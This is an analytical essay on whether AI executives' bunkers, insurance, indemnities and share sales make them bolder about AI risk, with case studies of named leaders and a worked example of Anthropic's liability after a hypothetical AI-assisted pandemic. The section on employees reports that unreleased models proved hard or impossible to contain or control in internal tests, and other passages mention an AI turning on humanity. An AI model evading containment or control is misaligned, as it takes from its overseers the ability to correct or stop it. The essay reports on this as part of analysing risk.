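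Selection is less of a problem here, because children don't choose whether to live through a disaster. The researchers also compared chief executives from a county hit by a disaster with others who grew up within 100 miles of it, and found similar results. They had to assume that people grew up where they were born, but the pattern disappeared when they assigned birth counties at random. A later study, reported in The European's *CEOs who endured childhood disasters show greater appetite for risky debt*, found that chief executives who had lived through childhood disasters preferred to borrow from bondholders, who supervise a company less closely than banks do.

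These CEOs had no hedge, so the study can't show how a shelter affects risk-taking. But it makes perceived insurability more plausible as a cause of risk-taking, because people who have survived something may come to expect to survive the next thing too. If so, a run of minor AI accidents could make some executives bolder, though an accident that killed people they knew might make them more cautious.

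### Insured households

Ordinary households buy protection far more often than executives buy bunkers, and researchers have studied the households more closely. Many of the households that buy insurance are the careful ones.

After severe floods on the Elbe and Danube in 2002, Thieken and colleagues (2006) surveyed German households. Those with flood insurance were slightly more aware of the risk and had done slightly more to limit damage than those without it. Hudson and colleagues (2017) found no sign of moral hazard in surveys from Germany and the United States. Insurance doesn't replace family photographs or prevent the misery of living in a wet house for months, so insured people still have reasons to keep the water out.

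These findings are less reassuring about AI than they first appear, because a household can't stop a river from flooding. It can only limit its own losses, for example by raising the boiler or sealing the cellar. The studies show that people who like one kind of self-insurance often like another, but they don't show whether such people would pay for a dam to prevent the flood.

The clearest measurement of who buys protection comes from Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), who studied insurance that pays for nursing homes and other long-term care. A survey had asked older Americans how likely they were to enter a nursing home within five years, and the researchers could check who did. People who thought they were likely to enter one were more likely both to have insurance and to end up in a nursing home, even after the researchers accounted for everything insurers knew about them. This is ordinary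 adverse selection, yet insured people as a whole used nursing homes no more than uninsured people did.

A second group of buyers explains this. Wealthier people, people who kept up with preventive health care and people who always wore seat belts were more likely to buy the insurance and less likely to need it. The two groups roughly cancelled out, so the total showed no sign of two strong kinds of selection.

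### Do safety devices make drivers careless?

Driving comes closer to the AI case because a careless driver can kill someone else. In the 1960s, the US government began requiring seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that the rules hadn't reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously, which researchers call risk compensation. In some of Peltzman's data, fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed.

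Later work supports a weaker version. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied American seat belt laws, which made people buckle up whether or not they were cautious by nature. They found that belts saved lives overall, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. But Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that NASCAR stock-car drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Racing drivers win by taking risks, and in that respect they may resemble AI companies more than commuters do.

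A taxi company in Munich provided another test when it fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking on slippery roads. Over three years, those cars had about as many accidents as the others, and observers riding in them noted that drivers turned more sharply and stayed in their lanes less well. Accidents across the fleet fell only after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst accident records. The researchers credited the new rules, but these applied to every driver at once, so other causes are possible.

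The difference between brakes and belts makes some sense, because better brakes let a driver go faster on every trip, while a seat belt helps only in a crash that most drivers don't expect to have. A bunker is more like the belt. It doesn't help an AI company release products sooner, so its owner gains from recklessness only if the company profits from speed, as AI companies often do.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied selection and risk compensation together and found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes. But the devices didn't significantly reduce collisions or injuries, which suggests that even these drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips.

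### Reading a shelter

An AI executive's shelter is therefore better evidence about what the owner fears than about how the owner behaves. If worried executives are three times as likely as relaxed ones to buy a shelter, learning that someone has one triples the odds that they are worried. It doesn't show whether the shelter made them less careful.

Worried people also don't necessarily protect others. The cautious buyers in the insurance studies wore seat belts and went to the doctor, which mainly benefits themselves. In the Leiden experiment, how much players spent on private protection was unrelated to how generous they were to strangers. A frightened executive might spend heavily on both a bunker and the company's safety team, or only on the bunker.

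Knowing when executives bought shelters would help more than a list of who owns what. If researchers also knew how each company's testing, staffing and release decisions changed afterward, they could follow the same person over time, as Boustanifar and Zhang did with Norwegian chief executives. This comparison could still mislead, because a frightening new laboratory result could lead someone both to order a shelter and to delay a product, which would make the shelter look as though it had encouraged caution. But if an executive became more frightened, bought a shelter and then cut back on safety, that would be much harder to explain without the shelter.

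## What AI leaders own, and why they say they accept the risk

Nobody has published a dated list of AI executives' shelters, so researchers can't yet make that comparison. The public record consists of some planning documents, a New Zealand citizenship, a few remarks in interviews, and many articles that repeat the same information.

The table sorts the best-known cases by type of evidence. Only the first four people listed direct AI development or used to.

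| Person | Role | What is reported | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Runs OpenAI | Weapons, gold, medicine and land in 2016; reinforced basements in 2025 | His own statements |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Runs Meta | An underground shelter in Hawaii | Planning documents; he admits to a shelter but says it isn't for doomsday |
| Ilya Sutskever | Former chief scientist of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence | A 2023 plan for a bunker for OpenAI's researchers | Hearsay from people who were present |
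| Elon Musk | Runs SpaceX, which also develops AI | No known bunker; hopes to settle Mars | His own statements about Mars |
| Peter Thiel | Investor, co-founder of Palantir | New Zealand citizenship and a rejected building plan | Documents |
| Unnamed Silicon Valley billionaires | Mostly unknown | A refuge of some kind for more than half of them | A guess by Reid Hoffman |

None of the reports used for the table lists a shelter for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, or Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They may not own one, or they may not talk about it, since anyone with a good hiding place has a reason to keep it secret.

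### Altman's stockpile

Altman has talked about his preparations for years. In 2016, he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, potassium iodide, water, batteries and Israeli army gas masks, as well as land he could fly to in Big Sur, on the Californian coast. In a longer excerpt reprinted by SFist (2016), he lists the disasters he and his friends discussed: a lethal synthetic virus, an AI that attacks people and a nuclear war over scarce resources. In a pandemic, his backup plan was to fly with Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

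Journalists have since disagreed about which disaster the stockpile was for. Business Insider reports that it was for a synthetic virus or nuclear war. Harrison Dupré describes it as something Altman could turn to in an AI-inflicted armageddon. Fortune (2023) merges two of his scenarios, so that AI uprisings cause the fighting over resources. AI was on Altman's list, but the gas masks and the potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, suit the other two disasters better.

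In 2023, an interviewer at a Wall Street Journal event asked Altman whether AI worried him enough to have a bunker. He answered that he had "structures" but no bunker, according to Business Insider, and added that "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

Altman went further in July 2025, in an interview with the comedian Theo Von that Fortune (2025) also covered. He said he had heavily reinforced concrete basements and had been thinking about building a proper bunker. He said this was because people had started dropping bombs again, "Not because of AI", as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'*.

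A famous executive might well want basements like Altman's for protection from attackers, without expecting civilization to collapse. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house* (Roytburg, 2026) covers the public reaction to an attack on his home that April. Altman already had the basements by then, so they weren't a response to that attack.

### Zuckerberg, Thiel and Hoffman's guess

The evidence for Zuckerberg's shelter is better, because Wired found the shelter in planning documents in 2023. It covers about 5,000 square feet beneath his compound on Kauai, Hawaii. RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* puts the cost of the whole compound at about $270 million and describes blast-resistant doors, an escape hatch, and separate energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg calls it a little shelter, like a basement.

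RTÉ points out that even $270 million is a small fraction of his fortune. For someone worth $200 billion, spending that much is like a household with $200,000 spending $270. Someone that rich could build a shelter without being very frightened or thinking much about what it is for.

Zuckerberg has also shown little fear of AI. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical". If he still thinks so, he has no reason to regard the shelter as protection against his own company's products. He might take risks with AI because he thinks the danger is small, but he would take those risks without a shelter too.

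Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days there. RTÉ reports that applicants normally have to live in the country for most of the previous five years. The authorities later rejected his plan to build a large complex into the hills of the South Island because of its effect on the landscape. Articles about AI and bunkers almost always mention Thiel, but he doesn't decide when OpenAI or Google releases a model.

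Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told The New Yorker in 2017 that he guessed more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance", meaning a hideaway in the United States or abroad. But he added that the decision overlapped with buying a holiday home. His figure is an impression from someone who knows many of these people, and it covers the makers of payment systems and social networks as well as AI, so it doesn't show how many people who run AI companies have a refuge.

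Two recent reports add little about individuals. The German magazine Der Spiegel covered the preparations of "AI princes" in November 2026. Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), a Russian summary, mostly repeats familiar items, including Altman's ten-year-old list. The less familiar item is that AI companies are reportedly modelling a cyberattack that would stop the financial system, the internet, power stations and the water supply at the same time. In December, the newspaper Bild reported that billionaires around the world were building bunkers, according to Lenta.ru's *Появились данные о подготовке миллиардеров со всего мира к апокалипсису* (2026), but that group is much wider than AI developers.

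### The bunker before the release

Only one item in the record connects a shelter to the decision to release an AI system. In 2023, Sutskever told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to people who were there. He also assured the researchers that going into the bunker would be optional. The journalist Karen Hao reported the remark in her book *Empire of AI*, and *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) retold it.

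The shelter he proposed would have guarded a small group against other people, not the AI, during a dangerous period after the release. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that the scientists who built it would need protection.

If Sutskever meant it literally, he was planning to remove one of the personal risks of releasing AGI before releasing it. That is close to the accusation against AI developers. A team that expected to be attacked might have waited longer without a bunker. But the remark doesn't show that the team would have tested its system any less, or that anyone would have delayed AGI if the bunker hadn't been ready on time. Sutskever might have been half joking. OpenAI apparently never built the bunker, so nobody could observe its effect.

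Later that year, Sutskever helped bring about Altman's brief removal as chief executive. Hetzner and Ivanova report that he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, thought Altman cared too much about paying the bills and too little about transparency. This looks more like advantageous selection, in which the same frightened person wants both a shelter and more restraint, than like protection making someone careless. But it is a single case, and the dispute was about more than safety.

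### Do they think it would work?

Public evidence suggests that Altman doesn't expect his preparations to work if AGI goes wrong. Before anyone asked about bunkers at the conference, he had said that a bad outcome would be "lights-out for all of us" (quoted in Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*). If we take him at his word, the extinction objection is strong in his case.

Altman might have said this even if it weren't true, because an executive who admitted to building a bunker against his own product would alarm customers and give regulators a statement to cite. But he has been willing to make alarming statements about AI. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

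More seriously, "if AGI goes wrong" covers only some of the disasters AI could cause. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that AI could knock out large parts of the internet or help bioterrorists, according to Reinboth's *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt*. Some people could survive either disaster, and supplies and remote land would help them. A synthetic virus was first on Altman's list in 2016. If someone used an AI model to help design that virus, his land in Big Sur would be a hedge against an AI disaster, whatever he had bought it for.

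The cyberattack in the Spiegel report is a similar case. With banks, power and water down, a person with gold, batteries and drinking water would be much better off than someone with a large bank balance. The modelling of such an attack suggests that people in the industry think about disasters in which a private stockpile would be useful. It isn't evidence of hedging, because companies have good reasons to model an attack, including preventing it.

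According to Maureen Dowd's 2017 account in Vanity Fair, Musk told Hassabis that people needed a colony on Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Thiel retold the story to The New York Times in 2025 and said that Musk went quiet.

If the story is accurate, it is the closest recorded example of someone losing faith in a hedge. Musk later helped found OpenAI in 2015 out of concern about AI. That order fits the theory, because people who stop trusting their protection should put more into prevention. But he also worried about Google's lead and had many other reasons to act. By 2023, he had founded an AI company that competed with OpenAI, even though Mars was no safer as a refuge than before.

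None of the people who run AI companies has said publicly that their own shelter would save them from AI. The idea that they feel protected by their shelters looks weak for disasters in which humans lose control of AI. It is harder to judge for an engineered virus or a cyberattack, because interviewers ask about "the AI apocalypse" and get an answer about extinction. They also ask about bunkers rather than money. It would be more useful to ask executives whether they expect to keep their fortunes after an accident that ruins the company.

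A hedge may comfort some people who haven't worked out whether it would help. Hoffman told The New Yorker that a refuge can act as a safety blanket for something that scares its owner. A calmer owner may worry less about disasters in general, including ones the refuge can't protect against. People do make this kind of mistake, and Altman's remark about AGI is evidence only of what he thinks when asked.

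### Rivals would build it anyway

AI leaders have given many reasons for building a technology they describe as dangerous, and outsiders have suggested more, so private hedges aren't needed to explain why they build it.

The most common reason AI leaders give for accepting the risk is that somebody else would build AI less safely. Altman, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI because they feared that a big technology company might rush to build AGI recklessly, and they wanted to build it first and safely, according to The Atlantic's 2023 profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*. People who left OpenAI later founded Anthropic with similar hopes, and Musk founded xAI, which gave each company more rivals to cite as a reason for continuing.

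A leader who goes ahead only because of rivals should welcome limits that bind everyone. In the same September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the US government to steer AI research. Reinboth reports that Amodei had made similar requests before, but this time Musk, Hassabis and Altman all agreed. Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

That is some evidence for the rivalry explanation, although agreeing with an essay commits a leader to almost nothing. Three weeks later, ntv's *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026) reported that AI companies were still rejecting state regulation despite their apocalyptic warnings. Companies' responses to particular bills are better evidence. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the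 largest models. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that opposes a bad bill may still want a better one. But if a leader opposed every enforceable limit, including limits on rivals, competition couldn't be the whole explanation.

A leader who accepts a limit could still have a hedge that affects how much risk they take, since even a founder with an excellent bunker would prefer not to need it. It is more useful to compare how companies behave once their competitors really have to slow down. If rivalry alone explains the risk-taking, a company should then take more time over safety, whereas a founder who feels protected would be less inclined to.

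### Confidence, curiosity and longer lives

Altman seems to regard releasing AI early as careful rather than reckless. He told The Atlantic that he had no regrets about ChatGPT and considered releasing it a public service. He said OpenAI could have worked privately for another five years and produced something astonishing, but then the public would have had no time to prepare. He doesn't apply this argument to every system, since he also described a dangerous one that OpenAI had built and would never release.

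This reason doesn't depend on how well Altman himself would survive. If it's sincere, he should change course when releases stop giving people useful warning or when his own company's precautions fail. A founder who relies on a hedge should respond less to such failures, as long as they threaten mainly other people. But any company has to look concerned after a public accident, so private messages or board minutes from the following weeks would be better evidence than a press statement.

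Curiosity may be another reason AI leaders accept the risk. Musk said at a product launch that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad and would at least like to be alive to see it. Fortune reported the remark in a July 2025 headline. Altman told The Atlantic that when he was younger, he felt mostly fear and anxiety about creating something far beyond humans, along with "2 percent of excitement".

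Someone who wants to witness the event may accept a great deal of danger without any protection, and so may someone who wants fame. A hedge could still add to either motive, because people who want to witness the event have to live long enough to see it. To separate the effect of the hedge from that of the motive, researchers would need to know whether a curious founder took more risk after gaining protection.

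The hope of a longer life is easier to quantify. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die of something. If success raised a person's remaining life from about 40 years to 1,400, their life expectancy would rise even with a 97% chance of disaster. His argument concerns what would benefit people alive today, not executives' private thinking. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

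Some executives care about longevity. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to human life. If the hope of living longer drives their decisions, they should hurry more to build advanced AI as they age or fall ill, and less if medicine starts to extend life without it. A shelter should matter less to a dying founder, who has few years left to protect. So if leaders hurried more after a bad diagnosis, longevity would be a much better explanation than hedging.

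### People who don't count extinction as the worst loss

Moral views can produce the same behaviour. Several people have reported that Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of intelligent machines. This is hearsay about a private argument, and Page no longer runs Google. Someone who sincerely held the view attributed to Page could accept human extinction without a bunker or any hope of surviving, because they would regard the machines as worthy successors.

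Altman once expressed part of this idea himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes his speculation, from a 2015 blog post, that evolution will continue and that humans "may go away" if they are no longer the fittest species. But he went on to say in the post that, as a human, he felt people should fight this. Quoting only the first part makes him sound far more relaxed about extinction than he was.

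Other technologists think slowing down is the greater wrong. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that preventing AI from saving lives is a form of murder, and ntv describes some tech billionaires as believing in progress however much it harms humanity. People with this view might support faster development even if they expected to be among the victims. Their stated morality implies that they wouldn't slow down if they lost their protection, contrary to what the hedge theory predicts.

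All of this testimony is open to doubt. Stoppel (2026) notes in *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* that critics think the warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are calculated. A frightening product sounds powerful, which is good publicity. But publicity can't be the only motive, since the heads of several larger technology companies would benefit from it too and have mostly played the danger down. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a 2023 statement, reprinted by Platformer, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

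Leaders' statements about the risk also change. In January 2023, Altman was talking about the possibility that AI would kill everyone. By that November, shortly before the board removed him, he was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. He might have learned something reassuring, or he might have found optimism more comfortable as ChatGPT became a huge business. His shelters probably had little to do with the change, since he had owned the stockpile for years.

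### What their employees think

Not everyone inside the companies shares their leaders' judgement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, these models had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

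Some researchers and employees fear that executives will press on, choosing profits over safety. Executives could do this even without private protection, because other people would bear much of the harm. Several others said that executives have become out of touch with how severe the risks are. If they're right, executives' mistaken beliefs are at least part of the problem.

Private hedges may not explain why employees are more worried than AI leaders. Employees are probably less protected than a billionaire, and they see many of the same test results, but they also don't have to raise money for the next model or answer to investors. The most alarmed employees may also have been the most willing to talk to a journalist. Either the lack of financial pressure or this selection effect could produce the gap on its own.

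The companies deny that they are ignoring the danger. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This matters for hedging because a founder who cancels a public release may still be running the company's most dangerous system internally.

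At least one employee has acted on such fears. Reinboth mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 because he thought his research was too dangerous. He gave up a job at a very valuable company, so his resignation is better evidence of sincere fear than a warning from someone who stays. Many of those who stayed may share his fear but think they can do more good from inside.

### Separating hedging from the other reasons

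The best evidence of whether private hedges lead to more risk-taking would be which dangers a protected leader neglects. Suppose an executive finishes a shelter stocked for a pandemic, and the company then cuts its work on screening dangerous biology requests but keeps funding research on controlling AI. Hedging would explain that pattern better than rivalry or curiosity, which would give the company reason to cut both.

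Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because an executive who had become convinced that loss of control is the main danger would also move money away from biological risks. Researchers would need the executive's estimates of both dangers from before and after the shelter was finished. Even then, if the executive came to think a pandemic was less likely, the reason might be a new scientific result rather than the shelter.

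Researchers could also study what happens when hedges fail. For example, New Zealand could tighten its entry rules, or a builder could discover that a popular type of bunker has faulty air filters. The owners would then be less protected for reasons unrelated to AI. If they went on to delay releases or spend more on safety than similar executives whose hedges were unaffected, that would be strong evidence that hedges make developers take more risk. But there are so few AI leaders that one unusual person could account for the whole result.

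Share sales involve more people. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and employees of newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before they can sell their stock. Because the company sets the waiting period in advance, nobody can time it to match a frightening test result. Researchers could survey employees anonymously just before and just after the wait ends, asking how likely they think a catastrophe is and how long they would delay the next model. If being able to sell affects their answers, those of employees with a lot of stock should change more than those of employees with little.

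But selling stock also reduces what employees gain from a fast, successful release, which should make them more careful. Their answers might therefore not change even if hedging has a real effect. A bunker doesn't reduce that gain, since its owner keeps all their shares.

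## What AI companies and their executives would pay today

Selling shares protects executives only from losses that would otherwise have reached them. After an AI disaster, insurers would pay first, then the company. If the company's money ran out, its shareholders would lose their investment. Claims on executives' own money usually come last.

Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it went public in November 2026 and had to describe its finances and risks to investors. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its stock market listing in 2027.

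Suppose criminals use an Anthropic model to help design a virus, and the pandemic costs $5 trillion. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people developing biological weapons (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The $5 trillion cost is also plausible, since the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

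Suppose also that a court orders Anthropic to pay for all of it, though a real court probably wouldn't. Anthropic would argue that the criminals caused the pandemic, and courts often refuse claims from people who lost income without suffering injury or property damage. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses near a huge gas leak.

### Insurance

In the past, few insurance policies mentioned AI, so a policy for hacking or faulty software might cover an AI accident without anyone having planned it. The industry calls this "silent AI". The law firm Fenwick describes a shift to explicit terms, which exclude AI more often than they cover it.

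Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, the standard cover for injuries and damage to outsiders. Regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and some exclusions took effect as early as January. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned about insurers' retreat in September 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help the United States build a market for AI cover.

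Insurers have only partly withdrawn from covering AI. AIG asked for permission to exclude AI but said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers now explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies leave it unclear whether many losses are covered.

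Insurers dislike AI risk partly because one faulty model could hurt thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about $100 million every year and can set premiums to match. But if the customers all depend on the same model, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion in one week.

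Anthropic warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

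Insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. The pandemic's cost was far larger than Anthropic's settlement, and even $1 billion of insurance would pay only 0.02% of it.

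The same newspaper reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims and had discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can hold money for claimants, but the company still bears its own losses unless the captive buys cover from other insurers.

Paying from its own funds should give a company more reason to be careful than outside insurance would, but the effect on an executive may be small. If a chief executive owns 1% of the company, a $300 million payment from its funds costs them about $3 million.

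Exclusions have a similar upside, because a developer has more of its own money at stake when an insurer refuses to cover AI accidents. But the insurer then doesn't inspect the developer's safety work, and victims of a large accident have one less source of compensation.

### The company's money

Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, about a third of the pandemic's cost. Anthropic doesn't have that money. The figure is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it mostly reflects profits that investors hope the company will make.

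Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus. The sale raised about $91.6 billion more before fees, based on the price and share numbers published by Anthropic (2026). The total is roughly $220 billion, before subtracting anything the company has spent since.

The pandemic would destroy much of the rest of Anthropic's value. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), customers can cut their usage quickly, but some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements, make its debts due early, and endanger its access to computers. A government might also order it to switch the model off.

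Anthropic has little profit to absorb such a shock. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Victims couldn't seize most of Anthropic's computers, because other companies own them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one financing company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic, and carries about $35 billion of debt. Some of Anthropic's own financing also adds debt without bringing in cash that victims could claim. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's interest-bearing promissory notes in place of chip rent.

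Anthropic's models, data and patents would be worth something to a rival, though possibly not the model that helped design the virus. This example assumes these assets sell for $100 billion.

Other creditors would also want a share. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. A bankrupt company can reject such contracts, but its suppliers can then claim for their losses. Suppose that the suppliers rent the computers to others and are left with claims of $450 billion, and that they and the victims are paid the same proportion of what they are owed.

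| Source of money | Amount available | Reaches the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance (assumed) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cash | $220 billion | $202 billion |
| Sale of everything else (assumed) | $100 billion | $92 billion |
| Total | $321 billion | $295 billion |

The victims recover about 6% of their losses, a sum equal to about 17% of Anthropic's first-day market value. Legal fees and payments to lenders with first claim on particular assets would reduce that sum further.

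The suppliers' claims matter more in a smaller disaster. If an AI-assisted cyberattack cost $100 billion and still drove Anthropic into bankruptcy, the victims would share $320 billion with suppliers who were owed $450 billion. The victims would get about $58 billion plus the insurance, even though Anthropic had started with enough cash to pay them in full.

A court could also give victims shares in the surviving company. The Californian electricity company PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 after a series of wildfires, and half of its planned $13.5 billion payment to victims was in its own stock. This worked partly because Californians still needed electricity, whereas an AI company's customers could move to a competitor. Victims who held Anthropic shares would also need the company to keep selling AI for their shares to keep their value.

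Google and Meta could pay more. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $132 billion in profit in 2025 and Meta earned about $60 billion, mostly from advertising. Much of that business might survive an AI disaster, so they have more to lose in court than a company that only sells AI. But they could try to confine the liability to a subsidiary, as American chemical companies have done with toxic waste.

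### The shareholders' loss

If Anthropic collapsed after a disaster, its shareholders could lose $1.75 trillion, but hardly any of that would go to the victims, because a fall in the share price destroys wealth without transferring it to anyone. Limited liability protects the shareholders from further claims, and anyone who sold before the disaster keeps the proceeds.

An executive who fears a share price of zero still has a reason to be careful, whether or not the victims get paid. But shareholders can lose at most 35% of what this pandemic costs, and they would lose the same amount if it cost $50 trillion.

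AI companies might expect to lose less if they think the government would rescue them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the prospect of a government bailout among the things that can make companies less careful. A government that depended on Anthropic's models for defence or hospitals might keep the company running and pay some of the victims itself. If the rescue also protected the shareholders, it would be free insurance for them.

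### Suing the executives

Shareholders would probably be the first to sue executives, for ruining the company. Anthropic is a Delaware company, as OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta were at the end of 2025. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness. Since 2022, it has also let charters excuse senior officers, except when the company sues them or shareholders sue on its behalf.

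A charter can't excuse directors' disloyalty, bad faith or deliberate wrongdoing, so they can be liable if they made no real attempt to monitor a vital risk or knowingly ignored warnings about it. Boeing's shareholders brought such a claim after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Dennis Muilenburg, whom Boeing had fired as chief executive, left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

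Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders of Meta settled a similar suit over users' privacy in 2025. Shareholders had asked for $8 billion, and the settlement was $190 million.

Anthropic's legal form makes little difference here. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But if the directors balance these badly, Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue, not the other people affected.

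Pandemic victims would have to show that an executive personally did something wrongful, such as ordering a release after the safety team found that the model could design viruses. A charter can't block these claims. Ninety pages of published risk warnings might even help the victims, since they show that the leadership knew about the danger. (The same pages help against investors, who can't easily say that nobody warned them.)

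An executive who lost such a case would first ask the company to cover the loss. Delaware allows companies to indemnify executives who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. Google and Facebook filed standard indemnity agreements for their directors and officers when they went public, and Anthropic's filed contracts include indemnification terms.

In a suit brought on the company's behalf, Delaware law generally lets the company cover an executive's legal costs but not the damages, because it would be paying itself. Insurance can cover both.

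An indemnity depends on the company's ability to pay. If the pandemic bankrupts Anthropic, its executives become creditors with a weak claim on what is left. Directors' and officers' insurance exists partly for this situation, but many of these policies exclude claims for bodily injury, which pandemic victims would be bringing. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, a trade newsletter, describes a much broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley. It covers any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, so an AI developer that accepted it would have almost no directors' and officers' cover left.

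Developers can probably negotiate something narrower, at a price. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance.

So the legal hedge works best in a moderate accident, where the company survives to honour its promises and the lawsuits concern money. It is weakest in a catastrophe that kills many people and bankrupts the company. Executives who remember that they have an indemnity and a large insurance policy, but have never read the exclusions, might feel protected in both cases.

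AI executives would have some reason to feel safe, because leaders of American public companies rarely pay damages from their own pockets. Bernard Black and colleagues searched for cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors (those who don't also work for the company) had done so, and found only about a dozen. None involved anything like a pandemic. Even so, suing individuals would barely help a pandemic's victims, since $10 billion from Anthropic's founders would cover 0.2% of the cost.

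### Criminal law

An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to the company or an insurer, so prison is harder to hedge against than a lawsuit. But prosecutors usually have to prove that a particular person knew about a danger or recklessly ignored it. That is difficult in a large company, where hundreds of people may have contributed to one decision. It is even harder when a criminal outside the company chose to release the virus.

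PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire. The court fined the company about $3.5 million, and no executive faced charges for the deaths. Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, did go to prison after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. He served a year for conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

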